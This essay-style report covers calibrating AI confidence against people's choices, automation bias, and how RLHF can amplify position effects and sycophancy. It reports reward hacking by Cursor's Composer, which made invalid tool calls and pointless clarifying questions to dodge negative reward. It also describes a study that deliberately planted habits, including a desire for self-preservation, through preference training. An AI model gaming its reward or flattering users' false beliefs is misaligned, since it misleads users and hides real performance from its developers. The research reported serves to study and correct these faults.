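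Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found a larger difference when 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles. A simulated AI gave advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. Advice improved accuracy by 20 points when the labels were well calibrated and by 2 when they weren't. However, "calibrated" meant that right answers had high confidence and wrong answers had low, so people could practically tell from the label whether to accept the advice. A truly calibrated model is still wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives 90% confidence. Fitting a model's confidence to people's choices also tends to inflate every confidence figure, which is a milder fault than attaching high confidence to the wrong answers in particular. The photo experiment is therefore a better guide to what would happen if confidence were fitted to choices.

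Other results are less worrying. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answer, but the quality of its explanation made a substantial difference. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) found that people made more accurate decisions about meals for diabetes when they could see confidence levels. Only 18 people were in that group, and they had already answered each question twice, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the questions again. Still, it would be unsurprising if a confidence figure helped, and the photo experiment also gives a reason to show one, as long as it's accurate.

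### Can people correct the figure themselves?

People might learn to discount an AI that is always too sure of itself. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI was right about which colour of dot was most common. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. People who got an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% in the last ten rounds.

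Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula that will look familiar:

log-odds that the AI seems right = b + w × log-odds of its stated confidence

People in effect do Platt scaling in their heads. After each round, they adjust b, their general trust in the AI, and w, the weight they give to its confidence. They had more trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. In that version, 44% of people never really learned the pattern.

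However, everyone found out after each round whether the AI had been right, and people seem to need that feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people adjusted to an adviser's quality only if they got explicit feedback on their answers. Without it, an AI that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Someone choosing between draft analyses may never find out which was best, so it would be unwise to count on users to correct an inflated figure.

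Feedback doesn't always solve the problem either. In a second experiment with the city photos, Li and colleagues told people whether the AI was over- or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. Most then recognised the miscalibration, and those with the overconfident AI followed less of its wrong advice. But they also rejected more of its good advice, and their overall results didn't significantly improve. People choosing a diagnosis are more like the photo group than the dot watchers, who had no opinion of their own and only had to learn to interpret one number.

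Trust can also change how often people agree with an AI whose displayed confidence is accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave doctors a simulated diagnostic aid with calibrated confidence figures. The doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when they reported high trust in it, and 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, and 40% otherwise. Trust wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not have caused all of these differences. But a confidence figure fitted to these doctors' choices would partly reflect how much they trusted the aid at the time.

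### The same idea, a higher rating

People's standards can shift even when they aren't deferring to anything. In a two-wave experiment on this problem, 63 researchers from six departments of one institution gave 7,938 ratings of research ideas. Most ideas came from an AI, but each researcher also rated one human-written idea in both waves, with the same wording each time. The experimenters used the first wave's ratings to tune an AI evaluator, which then selected new AI-generated ideas for the second wave.

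The tuning did not improve the ideas' scores once the experimenters adjusted for changes in how each researcher rated ideas. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but ratings of the unchanged human-written ideas also rose, by 0.44 points. Subtracting each researcher's own change in those ratings left a difference of −0.16 points.

The tuning may still have helped. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the real gain could be larger than the 0.29 points that first appeared. Subtracting the rise may also overcorrect. The researchers had seen the human-written idea before, and if familiarity made them like it more, that wouldn't apply to new ideas. Still, without the repeated idea, there would have been no reason to doubt the improvement.

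Because of this drift, a model's predictions of people's choices can become miscalibrated even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model predicts whether a scientist will give an idea at least seven points. If scientists become more generous, more ideas will reach that score, and a model that was calibrated in the spring will look underconfident in the autumn. The company could refit the model, but it should not conclude that the ideas have improved. The researchers kept roughly the same priorities, such as how much clarity mattered compared with originality, so a model might predict their rankings reliably for longer than their scores.

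### Another kind of "miscalibration"

Preference models predict which of two answers people will prefer, and companies use them to train and evaluate other models. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, report that such models chose a different answer from the majority of human judges in 39.4% of tested comparisons. They call this miscalibration, but unlike Guo and colleagues, they don't consider how confident the model is.

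A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it gives its preferred answer a 60% chance in every comparison, and the majority agrees with it 60% of the time, its calibration error is zero, but its miscalibration rate by the other definition is 40%. If the majority agrees with it every time, its miscalibration rate falls to zero, but its calibration error rises to 40 points because its confidence was far too low.

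Bharadwaj and colleagues used an AI to rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one respect, such as being longer, vaguer or more flattering. The 39.4% is how often preference models disagreed with people about these answers, so it doesn't estimate how often they disagree in ordinary use. For each of five features, the researchers collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs. Models that scored answers directly disagreed with people more than half the time about vagueness and jargon, but only about 15% of the time about lists and similar formatting. Further training on examples that penalised these features reduced the overall rate to 32.5%.

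These results matter to anyone who wants to save money by replacing human choices with a preference model's. Calibrating another model against the preference model would copy its bias toward vague answers, and the calibration chart would still look fine. Khan and Misri acknowledge a similar limit in their own test. An AI model wrote and labelled their questions, so "accuracy" means agreement with that model.

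### Better data, and what it costs

The best data for calibrating the probability of being right are checked outcomes, such as biopsy results or an expert's careful review of each answer. Collecting these data takes far longer than the calculation. Khan and Misri's calculation took 21 milliseconds, but they expect labelling the questions to take an afternoon.

A company may not need many checks to discover a serious problem. If 80 of 100 randomly selected options turn out to be right, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 72% to 88%, which rules out 92%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus two percentage points would take about 1,500 checks. Khan and Misri found that temperature scaling worked nearly as well with ten labelled questions per group as with many more, while Platt scaling needed about twenty. But fixes may not carry over to new kinds of work. Fitting a separate temperature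 for each group reduced calibration error in 31 of 33 versions of the model when the test questions resembled those used for fitting, but in only 21 when they came from a question set left out of the fitting.

The checks also have to cover a random sample. Companies will be tempted to check only rejected options, since those look suspicious. In the hundred cases, the AI's favoured option was right 80% of the time. Checking only the eight cases where people rejected it would give 25% (two of eight), and checking only the 92 where they accepted it would give 85% (78 of 92). Some outcomes are also slow to appear or impossible to observe. If a doctor rejects a suggested diagnosis and the patient recovers, nobody may ever learn whether the AI was right.

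Choices can be made more informative when checks are too expensive:

- **Blind choices** hide the AI's preference and confidence. Users lose whatever help these would have given them, and can still share the AI's mistakes, as the tutors judging praise often did.
- **Shuffled lists** allow a correction for position but not for misunderstandings, and some people get a worse order.
- **Repeated items** reveal drift and inconsistency. They use up people's time on answers that the company already has, and people may remember them.

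Asking users how sure they are is easy, but their answers won't be independent of the AI if the screen shows its confidence. In a randomised experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025, *As Confidence Aligns*) found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's.

A company can also combine a few checks with many choices. Suppose its checks show that accepted options are right 85% of the time and rejected ones 25%. (It should check extra rejected options to get the second figure, since eight cases are far too few.) If people then accept 9,200 of the next 10,000 favoured options, the company can estimate that about 7,800 of those and 200 of the 800 rejected ones are right. That gives the correct accuracy of 80% without checking any of the 10,000.

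This works only while people keep choosing the same way. If they start deferring more and accept 96% of favoured options, the same calculation will give 82%, even if the AI hasn't improved. The company would have to keep checking a sample of cases, especially after changing what the screen shows.

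## What does a model learn when it is trained on people's choices?

Fitting a model's confidence to people's choices changes the score shown beside an option. Companies also train models to write more of what people pick. If people picked an option because it was listed first, or because the AI argued for it, the next model may write more options like it, regardless of their quality.

### From a choice to a changed model

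The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, describe how it works:

1. People see two answers to the same request and choose one. The company stores each pair, with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected.
2. The company trains a reward model, which gives every answer a score. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

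loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

3. The company trains the language model to write answers that get high scores, but subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model it started with:

objective = average score − λ × drift

In the second step, σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is 0.69 if both answers have the same score, 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher, and 2.13 if the rejected answer does.

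In the third step, drift (KL divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and λ is the penalty weight. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answers, and its scores for very different ones may be meaningless.

Some companies skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. In theory, this optimizes the same objective as training with a reward model.

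These formulas don't represent the reason for a choice, so a choice has the same effect on the reward model whether the person read both answers carefully or read only the first.

### One style, always listed first

Suppose an email tool writes one formal and one chatty reply to every message. People like the two styles equally, but the tool always lists the formal reply first. With the first-place bonus of 0.52 from the earlier email example, people will pick the formal reply 63% of the time.

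The reward model receives the two texts but not their positions. Its loss is smallest when its scores predict a 63% chance that the formal reply is chosen, so it scores formal replies 0.52 points higher.

The effect of this gap on the language model depends on the penalty weight. Training pushes the model towards formal replies until any further push would add as much penalty as reward. That happens when:

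log-odds after training = log-odds before training + score gap / λ

If the model was equally likely to write in either style before training, its log-odds of a formal reply were zero. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training raises them to about 5.24, or odds of about 190 to 1. Moving from 50% to 99.5% formal replies raises the average score by 0.26 and the penalty by only 0.07.

| Penalty weight | Odds of a formal reply after training | Share of formal replies |
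|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 2.9 to 1 | 74% |
| 0.25 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 190 to 1 | 99.5% |

With a penalty weight of 1, the model writes formal replies exactly as often as people picked them. With lower weights, it writes them much more often. The company often wants this amplification, because if 63% of people pick the correct answer to a question, the model should give that answer nearly all the time. But lower weights also amplify preferences that had nothing to do with the text.

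Training amplifies small biases too. In HelpSteer2, the second response won about 53% of the pairs that had a winner. If that were a recency effect and one style always came second, the gap would be 0.12 and the odds after training would be 3.3 to 1 in that style's favor.

Real results may be quite different from these ideal ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use the same formula and warn that the actual amplification depends on the model and the training procedure, so it has to be measured. A reward model that scores thousands of different requests may also not fit any one pair of styles exactly.

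Shuffling the order of the replies removes this error. If the formal reply comes first half the time, it wins 63% of those comparisons and 37% of the others, or 50% overall, so the gap is zero. A company that can't shuffle might be able to estimate the first-place bonus and subtract it. Both corrections work because position isn't part of the text.

### What shuffling leaves behind

If people pick the more flattering of two replies 63% of the time, whichever position it is in, the gap is again 0.52 and the odds are again 190 to 1. But here shuffling their order does not change either number, because the flattery is part of the reply and moves with it.

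Shuffling doesn't remove the effect of persuasion either. In the farm trial, analysts sided with their agent on 86% of decisions. If an agent argued for weighting farms by production in every session, and its developer trained it on the analysts' choices, the agent's own arguments could produce a score gap of up to 1.8 in favour of that method.

A shared taste isn't necessarily a problem. If nearly everyone prefers short emails, the model should write short emails. But people may also like things that make an answer worse, such as agreement with a false claim they just made.

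Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse a user's false belief. When a request contains such a belief, the starting model's possible answers either agree with the user or correct the mistake. Light training makes agreement more common if the agreeing answers have a higher average score than the correcting ones. Heavier training can give a different result because a few answers with very high scores start to dominate.

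The average score depends on how strongly people prefer an answer as well as how often. Suppose agreeing answers beat nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time, but lose to the tenth 99% of the time because it is so clearly right. Agreeing answers win 54% of all comparisons, but their average score is slightly lower than that of the corrections because the one large loss outweighs the nine small wins. So a company can't tell whether training will push the model toward agreement just by counting how often agreeing answers win.

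Shapira and colleagues measured these scores using factual questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers per question and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy became more common on these questions and less common on the rest as the number of answers grew.

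It is somewhat reassuring that these reward models gave truthful answers the higher score more often than not. The risk is also smaller when the starting model gives correct answers with high confidence, because it then rarely agrees with users' false claims and training has little of that agreement to amplify.

Users of deployed tools may produce worse training data than paid annotators do. Someone who believes a false claim and asks about it will tend to pick the answer that agrees with them, while an independent annotator may know better. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on users' ratings of answers to their own requests makes models more sycophantic. They haven't tested this, but it fits a 2025 account they cite, in which OpenAI blamed a regression in its model's behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

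In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for several such faults in five reward models, four of them near the top of a public ranking. They kept only questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred that answer 24% to 63% of the time.

All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding this phrase to right answers cut the models' accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points. A language model trained on these scores would be rewarded for sounding certain, and people would then find it harder to tell which of its options to check.

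The five models also had a position bias, but a different kind from a rater's. Fein and colleagues put a list of possible answers in the request and changed the position of the correct one. The four newer reward models tended to be more accurate when it came first, and the older one when it came last. On multiple-choice maths questions, the older model's accuracy varied by a standard deviation of 28 points across the four positions. On general knowledge, one newer model's varied by less than one point. This doesn't show that the models learned the bias from people who favoured the top option, because the lists in these requests are different from the lists shown to raters.

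Correcting one bias in a reward model can create another. Older reward models favored long answers, so developers trained newer ones not to, and some now penalize length too heavily. One scored a right answer above a wrong one 81% of the time when the right answer was concise, but only 56% when it was wordy.

Fein and colleagues found the pattern of internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from unhedged ones. Removing it nearly eliminated the models' penalty for hedging without making them noticeably less accurate overall. The same method failed for sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems.

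### Training on the Tab key

Most of this research uses annotators or simulated choices, but Cursor trains its Tab model directly on what programmers do. The model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses Tab to accept the edit. It handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

They explain the training with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

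0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. (The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of jumps to other parts of the code.)

The reward doesn't depend on whether the code works. A plausible but faulty suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.05. A correct but unfamiliar one with a 20% chance has an expected reward of −0.05, so a model that maximizes reward should not show it. Programmers do reject a lot of bad code, so acceptance is still a useful signal, but the model can't learn from it to avoid faults that programmers don't notice.

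Cursor reports that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both models had about the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, programmers accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and were interrupted less often. That is an improvement even if the new model is no better at writing code.

The method needs users' choices about the current model's suggestions, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes one and a half to two hours.

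In 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it on a set of test problems. In comparisons on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

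These signals are better than a press of the Tab key, because a programmer who accepts bad code may delete it an hour later, and the deletion would count against the model under the first signal. But bad code can also stay in place for months because nobody has found the fault.

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded every case with an invalid call from the training data. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those cases could never receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Discarding them was similar to leaving rejections out of a log, except that here the model could exploit the omission.

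Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. If the rewards were the same as in the Tab example, an edit with a 20% chance of success would have an expected reward of −0.05. A question would have an expected reward of zero, so asking one would be better than making the edit, even if the question was pointless. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

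Cursor argues that this sort of cheating is hard to sustain with real users, because people trying to get work done will complain. That seems right for an agent that stops editing code, but less convincing for habits that users enjoy or can't see, such as hiding an error that would otherwise stop the program. Cursor caught the clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, which only works for habits that affect something the company has thought to measure.

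### One greeting, three ratings

A model trained on people's choices learns their preferences only if they have preferences about what they are judging. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often don't. One person in a widely used dataset rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly offer of help, as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions.

The researchers looked for cases where someone had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In one dataset, about 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. In another, where people rated how harmful a request was, 36% did, but many of those pairs contained requests that actually differed in harmfulness. Among the pairs the researchers judged equivalent, 17% had ratings that differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear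 reactor's controls and 0 to the same request in different words.

They examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the material was identical. They attributed 57% to people having no real opinion and 32% to opinions formed on the spot. For instance, someone could see a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as balanced one day and evasive the next. These percentages apply only to cases already selected for being inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings reflect no real opinion.

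Random votes do limited harm to training. If 80% of people prefer one of two answers, but half of all votes are coin flips, that answer still gets 65% of the votes. The gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62, but the preferred answer still scores higher. A bias that pushes many people in the same direction is worse, because more data will only reinforce it.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

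That's a large change, but it isn't clear that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent, so a filter for consistency may favour people who find everything harmful. The researchers acknowledge that whether filtering improves reward models is still an open question. They also accept that people may have much firmer preferences when one of two answers is plainly better, as can happen with code.

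Raters may also share errors because of the strain of their work. Paid annotators sometimes spend long shifts reading about violence and self-harm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that this strain leads annotators to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation, and that the reward model then learns to score those answers higher.

If 20% of judgments come from raters under such strain, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer, that answer's overall share rises by 3 points, from 50% to 53%. With a penalty weight of 0.1, this is enough to produce odds of 3.3 to 1 in its favor.

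Hiring more raters from the same place wouldn't help much. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their judgments give about as much information as those of 48 independent people. Even 1,000 independent raters would show the 3-point shift if a fifth of them were under strain.

So far this is only a hypothesis. The evidence on strain comes mostly from content moderation rather than from people comparing AI answers, and nobody has measured how strain affects their choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions to test the hypothesis, including that a rater's preference for validating answers should grow with exposure to disturbing material. Only AI companies could check this prediction, using their own records.

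### Good answers with a habit attached

People can only choose among the options they see, and the model being trained often wrote those options. Hahm and colleagues show how this can make training go wrong even when every choice is sensible.

Researchers built a model that, when a request contained the words "can you", wrote either good answers that repeatedly mentioned the word "AI" or poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. It tended to rank the good answers first, so the reward model learned to give higher scores to answers containing "AI". After training, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to 100%.

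When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. A survey of human raters gave much the same result as GPT-4.1's rankings. In 36% of the raters' pairs, only the chosen answer contained "AI", and in about 1%, only the rejected answer did.

The method also worked for praise of Coca-Cola, sexist claims and a desire for self-preservation. Even when the answers with the habit were only slightly better, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised the habit's frequency from 11% to 33%. The frequency didn't rise when those answers were no better than the others.

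Replacing the reward model didn't solve the problem. Four outside reward models preferred answers without the word when all else was equal, but they still picked answers that contained it, because those were the good ones. Two reward models designed to resist such errors limited the word's frequency to at most 59% and 67%. But the resulting models beat the original only 64% and 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for the best alternative. The researchers had made the habit inseparable from quality, so they could hardly remove it without making the answers worse.

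The habit can spread to other models, but more weakly. Hahm and colleagues used the biased reward model to train two models that didn't have the link between quality and the word. The word's frequency rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

The researchers created the link deliberately, so it is an open question whether this happens in ordinary training, but a milder version seems likely. A model's best analyses might also be its longest, or its most careful legal answers might all favour settling out of court. When people choose those answers for their quality, their choices will also count in favour of length or settling. If all three options in a list favour settling, no choice the user makes can count against it.

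### Round after round

Companies can repeat the cycle, with each model writing the options for the next round of choices. Suppose half of a model's drafts are formal and half are chatty. It shows people two drafts at random, and they pick the formal one 60% of the time when the styles differ. The company then trains a new model to copy the drafts that people picked. If p is the share of formal drafts, the next share is:

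p + 0.2 × p × (1 − p)

The share rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 89% after 10 and 99% after 20. Each step is small and accurately reflects what people chose.

Mixing in drafts from elsewhere stops the shift. If half of each round's training data comes from a fixed collection with equal numbers of formal and chatty drafts, the share settles at about 55%. If only a tenth comes from that collection, the share settles at about 79%.

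People's tastes may change during this process. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which people gradually come to like whatever the model produces. Without outside data, the model can end up producing only one kind of output, and any kind can become that one if it starts far enough ahead in both the model's output and people's tastes. Even a style that people slightly dislike can take over if it is common enough and tastes adapt quickly. With enough outside data, the system reaches the same mixture wherever it starts.

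Their proof assumes that people have no stable tastes to return to, and their experiments used small image and text models. Companies also train models on much more than people's choices. Still, other work has found the same drift even when tastes are fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a model trained repeatedly on chosen images produced more and more airplanes, the most popular of its ten categories. In the same experiment, a limited amount of real data did not protect the model against people who chose images maliciously.

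### Forty-eight songs

Whether such a loop grows unchecked depends partly on how much people rely on their own judgment. The classic evidence is Music Lab, an online experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. Participants could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Only some saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

The researchers ran eight separate "worlds" in which people saw the songs' download counts, each with its own history, and one in which people didn't see them. They ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in random order and then with the most downloaded at the top. Showing the counts made success more unequal and less predictable, so a song could be a hit in one world and fail in another. The effect was stronger when the most downloaded songs came first.

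Hashemi, Ji and colleagues reanalysed these data in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) to see whether people corrected early mistakes. They compared each song's downloads with its popularity in the world without counts, which indicates how much people liked it without others' influence.

| Order of songs | Correlation in first half | Correlation in second half | Worlds that improved |
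|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.63 | 0.77 | 8 of 8 |
| Most downloaded first | 0.58 | 0.66 | 7 of 8 |

Downloads came closer to people's independent tastes over time in 15 of the 16 worlds. The correction was incomplete, and it was smaller with the ranked list, probably because people add information when they listen to an unpopular song and like it, but are less likely to find that song at the bottom of a list.

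Hashemi and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 13 language models in place of people. Each of the 168,480 simulated participants had a personality description that included favourite types of music. Each chose four titles from a list of 48 new songs, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. The models followed the crowd much more than people had. On average, their recommendations differed from their independent choices about nine times as much as people's did when the list was in random order, and four times as much when it was ranked.

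They also mostly did not self-correct. With ranked lists, the average change between the two halves was close to zero. For all 13 models, the first 30 participants' recommendations predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because people heard the music and the models only read lyrics, which may be a weaker basis for an opinion. More capable models were less prone to herding, and GPT-5 was close to the human level with ranked lists, so newer models may herd even less. But if a company saves money by having AI judges choose among options, and the judges can see earlier votes, it shouldn't count on them to correct early votes for a poor option.

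It also shouldn't count on people in every case. A Music Lab participant could find out in three minutes whether a song was any good, but people choosing between data analyses often get no such feedback.

### Showing the second choice on purpose

An option that always appears at the bottom of a list has little chance of being chosen. If the company ranks options by past choices, a good option that few people happened to choose early on could stay at the bottom for a long time. The remedy is random exploration, which means occasionally showing something other than the current favourite, or showing the options in a random order, to find out what people would choose.

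Randomizing the order of options can be done while affecting few people. Suppose a tool shows 10,000 two-option lists a day and orders 5% of them by coin flip. About 250 people a day would see the options in reverse order. With the 500 randomized lists, the tool's developers could estimate the share of people who prefer each option to within about four percentage points, and ten days of data would narrow this to about 1.4 points.

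Music Lab offers some support for exploration, since popularity was closer to independent taste when the songs appeared in random order. The two versions of the experiment had different participants, so the order may not explain the whole difference. Cursor's training of Tab also depends on chance, because it lets the model vary its behaviour and rewards what turns out well. If the model always made the same suggestion, training would provide no evidence that another was better.

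A hospital shouldn't put a bad diagnosis first to see who accepts it. As with random swaps of search results, changing the order of options to learn how people choose does the least harm when the options are about equally good. That is also when the AI's own ranking is least informative.

However, exploration only shows what people think of options the model already writes. If every legal memo it writes leans towards settling, shuffling the memos will never produce one that argues for a trial, so someone has to add one from outside.

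## What makes people's choices more independent of the AI?

Shuffling lists and weighting clicks can make the records of people's choices more informative, but people may keep deferring to the AI. Designers have also tried to change the choices themselves, mostly by altering what people see and when.

A choice is independent of the AI if the person would have made it whichever option the AI had favoured. Independent choices can still be bad, since someone who picks by tossing a coin is also independent of the AI. A useful remedy for automation bias gets people to reject more of the AI's bad options without rejecting too many of its good ones, so a test of the remedy has to count both kinds of rejection.

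### Deciding first

One popular remedy is to ask people for their own answer before they see the AI's. The AI's answer then can't anchor their first impression, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick, habitual thinking. Doctors used other forcing functions, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, long before they had AI.

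Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. People looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour from another list. A simulated AI named the ingredients it recognised and suggested four replacements, with reasons. One group had to answer before seeing this advice and could then change their answer. Another had to click a button to see the advice, and another had to wait 30 seconds for it. Of the three comparison groups, two saw the advice immediately and one had no AI.

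The forcing functions significantly reduced overreliance compared with immediate advice, but people still accepted some wrong advice in cases where they would have done better alone. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction could end up rejecting those designs. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than people who don't, although the second group presumably needed more help.

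The heart-sound trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, was less encouraging. According to Neely, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI, and the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Even when asked directly, only 37.5% of the physicians said the AI had got worse.

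Some of the physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer, but this didn't improve their performance. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

The AI gave only wrong answers in that block, so the physicians had to reject its advice to answer correctly. Overall, they therefore accepted at most 42% of its wrong answers, a smaller share than the tutors judging praise did. Those who judged first accepted at most 48%, and the others at most 35%.

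Deciding first may help with meals and fail with heart sounds because a first opinion is most useful when it is likely to be right. Anyone can see from a plate that the AI has mistaken one food for another, but in the heart-sound study, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in the last block. A physician whose first guess was wrong might have taken the AI's agreement as confirmation and not checked further.

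The studies also made different comparisons. Buçinca and colleagues' main result combines three forcing functions, so it doesn't show how much deciding first contributed. And the 13-point gap between the two groups of physicians could be partly luck. If each group had 24 people whose scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to 27 points. This evidence is too weak to conclude that deciding first does harm or to call it a proven safeguard.

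People also give up their first opinions quite readily. In the diabetes experiment by Chen and colleagues, all 108 participants answered each of 20 questions alone before seeing the AI's answer. The table shows how they responded to the AI's answer before it gave any explanation.

| AI's answer | First answer | Cases | Changed from right to wrong, or wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 203 | 94 (46%) |
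| Right | Wrong | 481 | 200 (42%) |

In this experiment, people abandoned right answers after bad advice about as often as they corrected wrong answers after good advice. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer still left many errors. It may have prevented some, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first.

How long it takes people to record their own answer before seeing the AI's options depends on the task. Naming a diagnosis takes a few seconds, but a lawyer who forms a full view before reading three AI-written memos does nearly as much work as writing one. It is probably more practical to ask for a first view only on the few decisions that matter most, as Anthropic's researchers suggested after the farm trial. Even if the recorded answer changes nobody's mind, it leaves a trail for later audits, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push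 Humans Out of the Loop*.

### Reading the AI's summary last

People who don't have time to form a complete view can at least look at some of the evidence before reading the AI's account of it. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this order matters. In the study, 278 people considered buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. For each product, they read the description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and then the other. After each step, they rated the product on a five-point scale.

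The AI's summary moved people's opinions of the product by about 0.9 points in the direction it favoured when it came before the reviews, but by only about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either order.

People also underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. In about 28% of cases, the summary had moved someone's rating more than the reviews had, but the person ranked the reviews as more helpful. People made the opposite mistake in only about 5% of cases. Designers who ask users how much the AI influenced them will therefore tend to get underestimates.

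These effects may be larger than those of ordinary summaries, because the researchers rewrote real summaries to make them thoroughly positive or negative. Less influence is also not always better, since an accurate summary of 500 reviews deserves more weight than four reviews from the top of the page.

Cursor could apply the same idea by holding back its judging agent's comment until the programmer has opened all three sets of changes. Some programmers would open them without reading them. A delayed comment also saves less time, and saving time is the main reason people want one.

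### Questions and counterarguments

An AI can also ask questions that make people examine its suggestion. Mitchell and colleagues propose prompts such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at important moments. A more specific question might work better, such as "which input would make this fix fail?", which a programmer can answer by running the code.

Chen and colleagues gave 18 of their participants AI-written questions of this kind. They conclude that the questions encouraged deeper reflection, but accuracy didn't improve significantly (p = 0.302). People also found the questions less useful and harder to use than written explanations, giving them an average score of 3.9 compared with 5.4. With only 18 people in the group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but the results give little reason to expect a large one.

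Another approach is to have the AI argue for every option instead of only the one it recommends. This addresses the one-sidedness that probably caused much of the deference in the farm trial. However, explanations alone don't reduce overreliance, according to earlier research reviewed in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026). Buçinca and colleagues suggest this is because people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't evaluate its content.

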